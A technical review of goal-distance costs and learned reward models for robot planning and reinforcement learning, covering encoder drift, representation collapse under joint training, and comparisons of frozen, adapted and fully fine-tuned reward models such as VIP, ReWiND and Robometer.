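Even a perfect encoder would not make planning reliable for distant targets, according to Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*. They tested five frozen encoders, including DINOv2, on simulated manipulation tasks that took 16 to 53 steps. When the model predicted five steps ahead, it reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets five to ten steps away. They then replaced the predictor with the simulator and the latent distance with the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. Success still fell from 92% for targets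 five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away.

This happens because good actions don't always reduce the distance straight away. A gripper may have to move around an object before grasping it, and a short prediction ends before the detour reduces the distance. Predicting as far as the goal raised success without replanning from 23% to 47%, but it takes more computation and gives errors more steps to build up. The alternative is a cost function that measures how much of the task remains.

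### Learning a goal cost over a fixed encoder

In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (November 2026), Mylonas and Spyropoulos learned such a cost without retraining the encoder or the predictor. Their encoder is I-JEPA, which learned by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of photographs. They used two navigation tasks: DotWall, in which a ball has to pass through a doorway between two rooms, and their PointMaze, which is a U-shaped corridor.

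They first mapped the latent distance from every position to a goal. With both I-JEPA and DINOv2, the distance was often a good guide near the goal, but it could also be low just across a wall from the goal, where the ball looks close but has a long way to travel, so a planner that minimizes this distance gets stuck at the wall.

The remedy is a small adapter $A_\theta$ that transforms each patch embedding before the planner compares it with the goal's:

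$$c_\theta(z,z_g) = \frac{1}{ND}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|A_\theta(z_i)-A_\theta(z_{g,i})\big\|_2^2, \qquad N=256,\ D=1280 .$$

Here $N$ is the number of patches and $D$ is the number of features per patch. The adapter has a 64-feature bottleneck and initially changes nothing, so the first plans use the raw distance.

It learns from the order of events. If the ball reached the goal, an image $l$ from late in the attempt should usually have a lower cost than an earlier image $e$. The loss penalises the adapter unless it is lower by at least a margin $m$:

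$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; m + c_\theta(l,g) - c_\theta(e,g)\},$$

where $g$ is the goal image and each image stands for its embedding. Detours would make some of these comparisons wrong, so the method first cuts out loops where the ball returned to a place it had already visited. Failed attempts contribute too. The method ranks their images by how close they come, in adapted latent distance, to routes that succeeded.

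All this depends on having successful attempts to learn from, which the raw distance can provide only near the goal. The curriculum therefore starts there:

1. Place the ball in a small square around each training goal, plan with the current cost and record what happens.
2. Fit the adapter to the comparisons collected so far, then use the new cost for the next round of attempts.
3. After three rounds, widen the square and repeat until the starting positions cover the whole space.

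DotWall needed eight squares and 6,121 attempts, of which 5,721 succeeded. By the time the ball starts in the other room, the adapter has already learned a useful cost around the doorway.

The encoder could stay fixed because its features already supported accurate predictions. The problem was how the planner compared them, and an adapter can enlarge differences that count too little and shrink those that count too much. The predictor could also stay fixed because it still takes in and predicts ordinary I-JEPA embeddings, not the adapter's output, so its training remains valid. Changing the encoder would alter both the predictor's inputs and its targets.

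Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested both costs on the same 50 cases per task, with goals the adapter hadn't trained on:

| Test cases | Raw distance | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 54% | 98% |
| DotWall, goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| PointMaze, all | 82% | 96% |
| PointMaze, detour needed | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

The gain comes almost entirely from cases that need a detour. In DotWall, the adapter solved 22 additional cases and lost none, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. In PointMaze, the gain is seven cases and is less certain.

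The adapter also improved the distance measure in room layouts it wasn't trained on. Mylonas and Spyropoulos moved the wall and door to four new places, compared pairs of positions, and checked how often the one with the shorter route to the goal had the lower cost. For positions across the wall from the goal, the raw distance ranked 48.5% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing, and the adapted distance ranked 77.1% correctly. They didn't run the planner in these layouts.

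Learning a cost from the order of frames can also help an end-to-end encoder. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) does this with LeWM's encoder and predictor, and matched or beat LeWM in every environment tested.

The adapted cost is still a distance, so it is the same in both directions. That suits a maze but not a task such as pouring, which is much harder to undo than to do. The curriculum also needs a success signal and a way to start the robot close to the goal. Covering the space with starting positions is practical for a ball with two coordinates, but the number of positions needed grows very quickly for an arm with several joints and a table of loose objects.

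## What happens to a goal distance when its encoder is trained

Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained only an adapter on top of their encoder, so its embeddings stayed the same. Many reinforcement-learning systems keep training the encoder. In *VIGOR* (2026), for example, a single encoder supplies the world model, the critic and the planner, so training one of them changes what the others receive. If the reward is a distance in the same encoder's latent space, it changes too.

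Robot learning has used goal-distance rewards for years. *Hyperparameter Auto-tuning in Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2020) describes agents that set their own goals and receive as reward the negative distance to the goal in a learned latent space. *GoalLadder* (2025) trains an encoder on images the agent collects, then rewards the agent for approaching whichever image currently ranks as the best goal.

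### How far the reward can move while the robot stands still

Let $f_t$ be the encoder at training step $t$, $o$ the current image and $g$ the goal image. The reward is

$$r_t(o) = -\left\| f_t(o) - f_t(g) \right\| .$$

Let $\delta_t(o) = \|f_t(o)-f_0(o)\|$ be the distance that an image's embedding has drifted since step 0. The difference between the two current embeddings splits into three parts:

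$$f_t(o)-f_t(g) = \big[f_t(o)-f_0(o)\big] + \big[f_0(o)-f_0(g)\big] + \big[f_0(g)-f_t(g)\big].$$

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The new distance is therefore at most the old distance plus $\delta_t(o)+\delta_t(g)$. Swapping steps 0 and $t$ gives the same limit in the other direction, so

$$\left| r_t(o) - r_0(o) \right| \le \delta_t(o) + \delta_t(g).$$

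The reward can change by as much as the sum of the two drifts, even if nothing in the scene has moved. If the reward uses squared distance, this limit is multiplied by the sum of the old and new distances, so the same drift can change the reward more when the goal is far away.

The bound describes the worst case. If training shifts every embedding by the same vector, the distance doesn't change, as long as the program recomputes the goal's embedding. If the program used a goal embedding stored before the shift, a shift of length 0.3 would give the goal itself a reward of −0.3 instead of 0.

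A planner depends more on how states compare than on the reward's absolute value. For two images $A$ and $B$ with the same goal, the gap between their rewards can change by at most $\delta_t(A)+\delta_t(B)+2\delta_t(g)$. If the initial gap was larger than this, the state with the higher reward still ranks higher. When two plans have nearly equal rewards, even a small drift can reverse their order.

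### An update that favours neglecting the object

Suppose an encoder outputs two features, the gripper's distance from its target and the object's distance from its target, each multiplied by a weight. Both distances are zero in the goal image, so the goal's embedding is $(0,0)$ whatever the weights. In state A, the gripper is at its target but the object is one unit from its own. In state B, the object is at its target but the gripper is half a unit from its own.

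| State | Errors (gripper, object) | Reward, weights (1, 1) | Reward, weights (1, 0.1) | Reward, weights (0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

With equal weights, B scores better. Then an update lowers the object's weight to 0.1, perhaps because the training loss depended mostly on the gripper. Now A scores better, so a robot earns more reward for positioning its gripper perfectly and neglecting the object. The order reverses once the object's weight falls below 0.5. A's embedding drifts by 0.9 and its reward changes by the same amount, which is the most the bound allows.

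The encoder hasn't forgotten the object, since a probe could still recover its error, but the feature has lost most of its metric leverage.

The last column shows an update that shrinks both features equally. B still scores better than A, so a planner that only ranks states would make the same choice as before. But a fixed success threshold would now produce false successes. *The Laplacian in RL* (2018) describes a typical sparse reward, which is −1 while the agent is more than $\epsilon$ from the goal and 0 once it is closer. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, neither state counts as a success until the update shrinks their distances from 1 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.05. A robot that stops when it detects success would then stop in state A with the object still one unit from its target.

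Dividing the threshold by the average distance between random images would correct for uniform shrinkage, but not for a change in the features' relative weights.

### Rewards and values from an older encoder

Many reinforcement-learning programs store past experience in a buffer and train on it repeatedly. If they also store the rewards, the buffer will contain distances computed by different versions of the encoder. *GoalLadder* periodically recomputes the reward of every stored transition because the best goal image changes, but recomputing with the current encoder would also remove outdated distances.

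*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) takes a similar precaution with an encoder that infers hidden physical conditions from the robot's movements. The encoder stays frozen while the policy learns. When the method updates the latent model, it re-encodes all stored data, which keeps old and new conditions in the same coordinate system.

Correcting a critic takes longer, because it has to learn the new values. If drift changes the reward by at most $b$ at every step, the value of an unchanged policy can change by at most

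$$b\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a change of 0.01 per step can shift a value by 1.

### Training DINOv2 together with its predictor

In November 2026, Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, tested what happens to planning when a pretrained encoder keeps training. They started from DINOv2 and trained it together with the predictor of their world model, S-JEPA. The predictor receives a noisy version of a future frame's embedding and learns to restore the clean one, $x$, from recent frames and the robot's actions $a$. Leaving out the recent frames, the loss at noise level $\tau$ is

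$$L = \mathbb{E}\left\| P_\psi(x_\tau, a) - x \right\|^2, \qquad x_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_\tau$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. To score a plan, the planner puts the goal's embedding in place of $x$ and measures how well the predictor restores it, given the plan's actions. At the highest noise levels, the noisy goal contains almost no information, so the predictor outputs the average future it expects. The cost is then the squared latent distance between that future and the goal.

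This loss has an easy solution that ruins the encoder. DINOv2 produces 256 patch embeddings per image. If the encoder makes them all the same vector, the predictor can average the 256 noisy copies, which cuts the noise to a sixteenth, and recover much of the target without using the actions. The collapse is dimensional rather than complete, because the shared vector can still differ from image to image, but the whole embedding can then vary in at most 384 directions instead of 256 × 384.

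The training recipe has three safeguards against this. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the targets, with no gradient flowing through it. A penalty applies to any feature whose standard deviation falls below 1. The encoder's learning rate is 50 to 500 times lower than the predictor's.

The table shows success rates over 50 test cases per entry. Feature spread is the standard deviation of the target features, scaled to start at about 1.

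| Encoder training | Learning rate | PushT: spread | PushT: success | PointMaze: spread | PointMaze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | 1.00 | 90% | 0.99 | 98% |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ | 1.16 | 92% | 1.19 | 100% |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 1.29 | 90% | 1.34 | 96% |
| Penalty weight 1.0 | $10^{-5}$ | not tested | not tested | 1.60 | 82% |
| No penalty | $10^{-5}$ | 0.11 | 14% | 0.07 | 98% |

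With the penalty and a small learning rate, the trained encoders planned about as well as the frozen one on both tasks. Their features had changed little from DINOv2's. Training did not clearly improve planning, since the best PushT result is only one success above the frozen encoder's.

Without the penalty, success on PushT fell to 7 of 50 cases. The feature spread fell from 1.00 to 0.18 within the first 10,000 steps, but the training loss kept falling and so did not reveal the collapse. PushT depends on the position and angle of a block, which the encoder represents through differences between patches. Once those differences had nearly vanished, the planner could no longer measure how far the block was from its goal.

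The slowly updated target didn't prevent this collapse. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proves that targets without a gradient prevent collapse in linear models, but the result doesn't extend to this network, which is much larger. The learning rate was also higher than in the successful PushT runs, so the missing penalty may not explain the whole drop. On PointMaze, however, the features stayed spread out at the same learning rate when the penalty was present.

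Planning with the collapsed encoder still succeeded in 49 of 50 PointMaze cases. The planner only needs the ball's position, which one vector per image can hold. A linear probe recovered the position with an $R^2$ of 0.995, the same as for the frozen encoder. The planner also ranks plans by goal distance, so shrinking all the distances by the same factor would not have changed its choices. The simulator judged success from the ball's true position. A fixed threshold on latent distance could have counted failures as successes because the distances had shrunk.

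By contrast, the encoder with the stronger penalty had features more spread out than DINOv2's, but success fell to 41 cases out of 50. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the encoder's drift away from DINOv2. The probe's $R^2$ was still 0.974, so most of the position information remained, although the unexplained variance was five times the frozen encoder's. The drop may have come from this lost information, from worse distances or from worse predictions. The penalty weight and the learning rate both changed in this run, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the drop.

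Anyone relying on measures of collapse would therefore have accepted the PointMaze encoder that planned badly and rejected the one that planned well. A more direct check is to compare latent costs with true distances. Hu and colleagues did this on PushT, where S-JEPA's cost had a rank correlation of up to 0.95 with the true distance to the goal, but they give no such figures for the jointly trained encoders. PointMaze is the better test of latent distance itself, because its planner used only a very high noise level, while the PushT planner also used lower levels, where the cost is no longer a simple distance.

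The encoder learned from images in a fixed dataset of recorded movements, using a prediction loss and no policy gradient. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a changing reward would also change where the robot goes and what it sees next.

### What a policy gradient could do to its own reward

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. For an encoder with weights $\phi$ that it shares with the policy, the gradient is

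$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R\;\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\theta\big(a \mid f_\phi(o)\big)\right],$$

where $R$ is the discounted sum of rewards after the action. $R$ enters as a fixed number, so this update doesn't deliberately move the current image's embedding towards the goal's. But $\phi$ still changes, and the next rewards come from the changed encoder.

The danger is greater if the program also backpropagates through the distance. Training can then raise the reward by giving every image the same embedding as the goal, which is complete collapse. A stop-gradient on the reward blocks that gradient, but the embeddings can still drift.

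No published robot experiment appears to have let a policy gradient change a pretrained encoder while a goal distance from that encoder supplied the reward. The closest robot test is in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026). Its system, MPAIL2, learns from demonstrations without access to the actions. It trains a reward head to give high scores to changes that occur in the demonstrations and low scores to those in the robot's own attempts. Normally, only a prediction loss trains the encoder.

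In a simulated block-pushing task, they also let the gradients of the reward and value losses reach the encoder, scaled to the same size as the prediction gradient. In four of five runs, the embeddings of the demonstration images shrank to nearly a single point for part of training. This never happened in the normal version. During the collapse, the reward head could not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, so it gave the robot no useful signal. The average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

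This encoder started from random weights, and the reward came from a trained head instead of a distance. The added gradients came from the reward and value losses, not from the policy. The result shows that task gradients can destroy the embedding a reward depends on, but a pretrained encoder that receives gradients from the policy might behave differently.

Even in the normal version, the reward changed during training. Han and colleagues scored a fixed set of transitions with successive checkpoints and found that the rankings changed quickly at first and then settled. The policy lagged behind the changing reward. At iteration 200, the robot succeeded in 70% of attempts when it planned with the current reward and 36% when it used the policy alone. By iteration 500, the policy's success rate had risen to 63%, while planning's had fallen to 34%, apparently because of a fault in the planner's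 search rather than a worse reward. A builder could test a goal distance the same way, by checking whether the order of a fixed set of images changes as the encoder trains.

Outside robotics, *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) used a policy gradient to train a language model to give better answers. A small network computed part of the reward, called the shaping reward, from embeddings of the prompt and the answer. Chu compared embeddings from a frozen copy of the original model with embeddings from the model being trained.

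| Source of the embeddings | Variance of the shaping output over 1,000 steps | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.002 | 90.8% |
| Model in training | 0.087 | 87.1% |

Chu also gives a bound like the one for latent distance. If the small network's output changes by at most $L$ per unit change in its input, drift of size $\delta$ changes the output by at most $L\delta$.

The variances are hard to interpret, though. With a frozen encoder and a fixed shaping network, an unchanged prompt and answer should always receive the same score, so the variance should be zero. The reported 0.002 may reflect changes in the answers, as may part of the 0.087. The lower win rate is better evidence that the changing embeddings did harm, but that result may not apply to robot images and goal distances.

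### Keeping the reward separate from the policy

Some methods limit how far an encoder drifts. *RAIL* (2026), an imitation-learning method, saves a copy of the encoder before a round of updates and penalises changes in the policy's output relative to that copy. This keeps the policy's behaviour steady but wouldn't prevent a goal distance from changing. If the policy's output doesn't currently depend on the object error, shrinking that feature won't change the output, so the penalty would allow the change from weights (1, 1) to (1, 0.1).

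*VIGOR* instead pulls the embedding of a strongly altered image towards that of a mildly altered version of the same frame. The encoder being trained produces both embeddings, so they can drift together. The loss also scales them to length one before comparing them, which leaves their original lengths unconstrained.

A more reliable solution is to use a separate reward model that never trains alongside the policy. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, start from PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They first fine-tune it on demonstrations to predict both the next action and the number of steps left before the robot reaches the goal. If $d(o,g)$ is the expected number of steps left, the reward for one step is

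$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g).$$

A step that reduces the prediction from 20 to 18 therefore earns a reward of 2. The attempt counts as a success when $d$ becomes very small.

Before practice begins, the algorithm loads one checkpoint from this first stage as the policy and a separate one as the reward model. It then freezes the reward model and trains only the policy, using REINFORCE. The two models share no weights during practice, so updating the policy's encoder doesn't change the number of steps the reward model predicts for any image.

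Keeping the reward model fixed also keeps the rewards consistent with each other. Without discounting, the predictions for intermediate states cancel when the rewards are summed, leaving $d(o_0,g)-d(o_T,g)$. A robot that moves forward and then returns to its starting state therefore gets a total reward of zero. Suppose the model changes halfway through. It first predicts 20 steps to the goal from the start and 15 after the forward move, so that move gives a reward of 5. An update then raises the second prediction to 18 but leaves the first at 20, so moving back gives a reward of −2, and the robot ends where it began with a total reward of 3. The method uses a discount of 0.9, so the cancellation is not exact, but drift would distort the sum in the same way.

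With the frozen reward model, practice raised the success rate of real robots pushing blocks across a table from about 62% to 87%. The number of additional block-pushing episodes was only about 3% of the number in the full demonstration dataset. Ghasemipour and colleagues then replaced the blocks with a banana, which neither the policy nor the reward model had seen. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from about 63% to 85%.

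The experiments didn't include a reward model that changes with the policy, so the benefit of freezing it is unknown. The reward model's pretraining did matter. When every policy started from PaLI, policies improved most if the reward model was also based on PaLI, less if its vision and language parts had been trained only separately, and least if it started from random weights.

A frozen reward model can still be wrong. Ghasemipour and colleagues report that success can peak and then fall as practice continues, and suggest that the policy may be over-optimising the reward. The reward model may also misjudge failures that never appear in the demonstrations. Keeping it as a second model alongside the policy takes extra memory, but it doesn't have to run at the robot's speed because the program can compute the rewards afterwards.

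*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter, 2026), a concept paper with no results, proposes an arrangement that needs less compute, in which the policy and the reward share an encoder that has stopped training. The plan is to start from a vision-language-action model, such as OpenVLA or π0-FAST, whose vision encoder was already updated during earlier robot training. The encoder is then frozen while the rest of the model is fine-tuned for the new robot. A world model is trained on the embeddings, and the policy is improved by reinforcement learning inside it. The reward would be the negative mean squared distance to the goal's embedding.

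This order is meant to give the encoder the details needed for action before the reward is based on its embeddings. The freezing tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues suggest this may work only when the new set-up is close to the one in the robot data. VLA-Dreamer would move to a different robot, NICOL, so its encoder may lack details that matter there.

Mastouri Kashani and colleagues acknowledge that, even without drift, the distance may not fall steadily as the robot approaches the goal. They plan to test whether the embeddings contain object outlines and depth, but such probes can't show whether distance tracks progress. Comparing the distance with the number of steps left in recorded demonstrations would test that before any reinforcement learning begins. If the distance proves inadequate, they suggest supplementing or replacing it with a success classifier, a kind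 of reward model trained on labels.

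## Learned reward models with frozen, adapted and fully trained encoders

A reward model is a network that learns to score how well a robot is doing a task. It takes in one or more camera images $o$ and usually an instruction $\ell$, and outputs a number:

$$r = R_\psi(o,\ell).$$

A learned reward model, unlike a bare goal distance, learns from examples with known answers, such as rewards from a simulator, rankings of attempts or the order of frames in a successful video. Builders normally train the model first and then hold a separate copy fixed while the policy learns, as Ghasemipour and colleagues did. This lets the encoder adapt to the labels without making the reward drift during control. The model can still misjudge new kinds of failure that a policy produces while learning.

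### VIP: a frozen distance as the reward

The earlier practice was to skip the reward head. VIP, which Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, introduced, is a ResNet-50 trained on Ego4D's human videos. Its loss encourages the distance between a frame's embedding and that of the clip's last frame to shrink steadily as the clip plays. For a goal image $g$, the reward is the distance gained in one step:

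$$r_t = \|f(o_t)-f(g)\|_2 - \|f(o_{t+1})-f(g)\|_2 .$$

Ma and colleagues keep the VIP encoder frozen while the policy learns and treat it as part of the task's definition. In Franka Kitchen, a planner using VIP's reward solved about 30% of the tasks. When the planner tried more action sequences, success rose to 44% with VIP but often fell with R3M and an ImageNet ResNet. A stronger search is better at finding states that the encoder wrongly places close to the goal, so if the encoder measures distance poorly, freezing it leaves those errors uncorrected.

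Video pretraining was essential to VIP's success on four real-world tasks. Policies using VIP's reward and features succeeded in 6 to 10 of 10 attempts per task. Policies never succeeded when the encoder was instead trained with the same loss on only the task's roughly 20 demonstrations and then frozen. Because the encoder supplied both the policy's input and its reward, this comparison doesn't show which one caused the failures.

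### Rewarding DINO: ranking pairs of images

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether a small head could recover a simulator's hand-written reward from frozen features. The model receives two camera views and an instruction. A frozen DINOv3 encoder with 21 million weights turns each view into patch features, and MiniLM, a frozen text network, encodes the instruction. The trainable part first reduces each patch's 384 features to four. A four-layer head then combines them into a single score $s$, with the encoded instruction rescaling and shifting the features in the first three layers.

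The head learns from pairs of situations in the same task. Let $y=1$ if the simulator gives the first one the higher reward and $y=-1$ if it gives the second one the higher reward. The loss is

$$L = \log\left(1+\exp\left(-\frac{y\,(s_0-s_1)}{\tau}\right)\right), \qquad \tau = 2 .$$

Suppose the first image shows a gripper holding a door handle, the second shows it far away, and the simulator's label ranks the first higher, so $y=1$. If the model scores them 2 and 1, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-1}) = 0.31$. Swapping the scores raises the loss to $\log(1+e^{1}) = 1.31$ and makes the gradient with respect to the score difference about 2.7 times as large. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69.

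The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. The model therefore learns to rank its inputs, and no fixed score means "finished". Krack and colleagues don't train the model to detect success.

The training data came from 770 simulated attempts, a mixture of expert and random behaviour. On new attempts at the training tasks, the model ranked more than 80% of pairs of images correctly when their rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 of the task's full range. Accuracy was lower for larger gaps because some images look alike despite having very different rewards. The expert switches to random actions once it has solved a task, so an object may just have slipped from the gripper. These accuracies are somewhat optimistic, since they use the best camera set-up and wording for each task.

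The researchers also measured Kendall's $\tau$ (unrelated to the $\tau$ in the loss), which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order. Kendall's $\tau$ was much higher for expert attempts than for random ones, whose rewards stay low and differ little. This is a weakness when a policy learns from scratch, because it behaves almost randomly at first.

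To test transfer, they left out the task of closing a drawer, though the model had trained on opening one.

| Measure | Familiar task | Closing a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Kendall's $\tau$, all attempts | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kendall's $\tau$, expert attempts | 0.94 | 0.72 |

An accuracy of 0.51 is about chance. Krack and colleagues attribute the poor result to the simulator's reward for this task, which is almost always zero during random attempts, while the model's scores keep varying. This explains the correlation better than the accuracy, because their accuracy measure skips pairs with nearly equal rewards. The 0.72 on expert attempts is more encouraging. A model that ignored the word "close" would have favoured an open drawer, so this one probably used the instruction, perhaps helped by its training on closing doors and windows.

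The model had learned to score a simulated arm picking up a cube, and Krack and colleagues plotted its scores for real images of expert attempts on the physical arm. They had no true rewards to compare with these scores, so they report no accuracy, and the plots can only be judged by eye.

They then trained policies from scratch with PPO on eight of the reward model's own training tasks. The policies received object positions from the simulator, so the images affected only the reward. To the simulator's success signal $r^{\text{success}}$, they added the change in the model's score:

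$$r_t = r^{\text{success}}_t + \gamma\,s(o_{t+1}) - s(o_t).$$

As with Ghasemipour and colleagues' reward, these changes largely cancel if the robot returns to where it started. This form of reward suits a model that has learned only an order, because adding a constant to every score barely affects the reward. Most of the eight tasks could be solved only with the simulator's dense reward or the predicted one. A reward for success alone was enough for a few, and none of the rewards was enough for the assembly task.

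Frozen features can therefore support a useful reward in familiar simulated scenes. But Krack and colleagues did not train a version with an unfrozen encoder, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning would have helped with the drawer or the random attempts.

### ReWiND: progress from the order of frames

A real robot has no simulator to supply rewards. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, use time instead. In a successful video of $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$, and if the video doesn't match the instruction, the target is zero throughout:

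$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_\psi(o_{1:t},\ell)-t/T\big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}R_\psi(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},\ell)^2 .$$

Successful videos contain few mistakes, so the method simulates them by playing part of a video backwards, which can make a robot grasping a cup look like it is dropping the cup. If the method cuts a 20-frame video at frame 15 and rewinds five frames, the targets rise to 0.75 and then fall from 0.70 to 0.50.

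Time is an imperfect label for task progress. Krack and colleagues describe an expert that moves its hand away from a drawer before closing it. A model trained on frame order would learn to reward this detour, whereas their model lowered its score until the drawer closed.

ReWiND keeps DINOv2 and a MiniLM text encoder frozen and trains only a small transformer on their outputs, because the target environment supplies only five demonstrations for each of 20 simulated tasks. On 17 new tasks, its rewards were better than those of LIV, an image-and-language reward model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, and Video-Language Critic, which fine-tunes a vision-language model to score later frames higher. This is weak support for freezing when data are scarce, because the methods also use different losses and pretrained networks, and the main version of ReWiND also learned from about 356,000 recordings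 of other robots. A version trained without those recordings removes that advantage but not the other differences.

### Robometer: training the vision-language model

With far more data, the ranking of the two approaches reversed. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) started from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and trained it on more than a million attempts by 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The model inserts a trainable token after each frame and predicts progress and success from it. It also learns to choose the better of two attempts, which lets it learn from failures that have no progress labels.

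Liang and colleagues built their own version of ReWiND on frozen DINOv2 features and trained it on the same million attempts.

| Measure | ReWiND, frozen DINOv2 | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with time in successful videos, familiar datasets | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| The same, new scenes | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ between final rewards and the true quality of attempts, new scenes | 0.01 | 0.64 |

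The frozen version could partly follow a successful video but couldn't tell good attempts from bad ones. A larger head didn't fix this. Liang and colleagues enlarged ReWiND's transformer to 500 million weights, trained it with Robometer's progress and preference losses, and tested it on the simulated LIBERO tasks. Its Kendall's $\tau$ on new tasks was −0.14, compared with 0.92 for Robometer.

Robometer concludes that a pretrained vision-language backbone is essential, but this does not mean that the vision encoder must be trained. ReWiND's large transformer started from random weights, whereas Robometer's language model had already learned to relate words to images. ReWiND also appears to receive only one embedding per frame, and in DINO-WM a single summary vector did much worse than patch features from the same frozen encoder. Testing Robometer with only its vision encoder frozen would separate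 the effect of training the encoder from these other differences, but none of its published ablations does this.

The labels had a large effect even when the network stayed the same. In new scenes, a Robometer trained only to predict progress had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.31. Adding comparisons between attempts raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning on RoboFAC

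For a more direct comparison, Liang and colleagues adapted the trained Robometer to RoboFAC, a set of 10,722 mostly failed attempts at 16 tasks, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA trained 76 million adapter weights in the language model, plus the output heads, and left the vision encoder frozen. Full fine-tuning updated every weight. They also adapted the original Qwen3-VL in the same two ways.

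| Model | Correlation with time | Kendall's $\tau$ | Final reward, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, zero-shot | 0.652 | 0.436 | 0.141 |
| Robometer, LoRA | 0.875 | 0.786 | 0.271 |
| Robometer, full fine-tuning | 0.884 | 0.802 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-VL, LoRA | 0.701 | 0.067 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-VL, full fine-tuning | 0.727 | 0.102 | 0.008 |

Adapting Robometer to RoboFAC, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA, clearly beat using it without any training on that dataset. Full fine-tuning was slightly better than LoRA on all three measures, but the scores don't include variation between training runs. LoRA needed only one graphics card for about eight hours. Once a reward model has learned from a wide range of robot data, updating its vision encoder again may add little.

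The starting point mattered far more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Even with every weight trained, Qwen3-VL ranked attempts much worse than Robometer did zero-shot. Qwen3-VL's output heads started from random weights while Robometer's were already trained, so the gap doesn't come only from better backbone features. The LoRA run on Robometer also lasted only 500 steps, and longer training might have helped the models that started further behind.

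Robometer also works as a fixed reward on a real arm. A small policy learned to steer a frozen π0 by choosing the noise from which π0 generates actions. With Robometer's rewards, success at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table rose from 20% to 85% in about 40 minutes. With RoboReward, another trained vision-language reward model, success reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for moving the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

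Robometer has a similar weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on drawer opening in *CRITICHACK*. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Training a policy on its scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points.

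### Large Reward Models: a vision encoder trained for one output

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made three separate reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and chose different parts to train. All three learn from the order of frames and output their answers as text.

| Reward model | What trains | Zero-shot Qwen3-VL | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, from 0 to 1 | Vision encoder, the module linking it to the language model, LoRA | Mean error 0.378 | 0.302 |
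| Which of two images is nearer the goal | LoRA only | Kendall's $\tau$ 0.257 | 0.296 |
| Whether the task is complete | LoRA only | Accuracy 69.2% | 69.4% |

Training clearly improved the progress model but barely improved the completion model. This difference can't be attributed to whether the vision encoder was frozen, because the models' outputs, losses and measures also differ, and Wu and colleagues did not train a progress model with a frozen vision encoder or a completion model with an unfrozen one. The original model may already have predicted completion about as well as these training data allow.

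Each reward model stayed fixed while PPO improved a π0.5 policy in ManiSkill3, a robot simulator. To save time, the program computed a new reward only every ten steps and reused the last one in between.

| Reward for PPO | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Zero-shot Qwen3-VL, progress | 54.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Trained progress model | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

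Each reward was used to train only one policy, and success varied by one to three points between test seeds, so the progress model's lead over Robometer could easily be due to chance. Even the simulator's reward added only five points, which makes reward models hard to distinguish.

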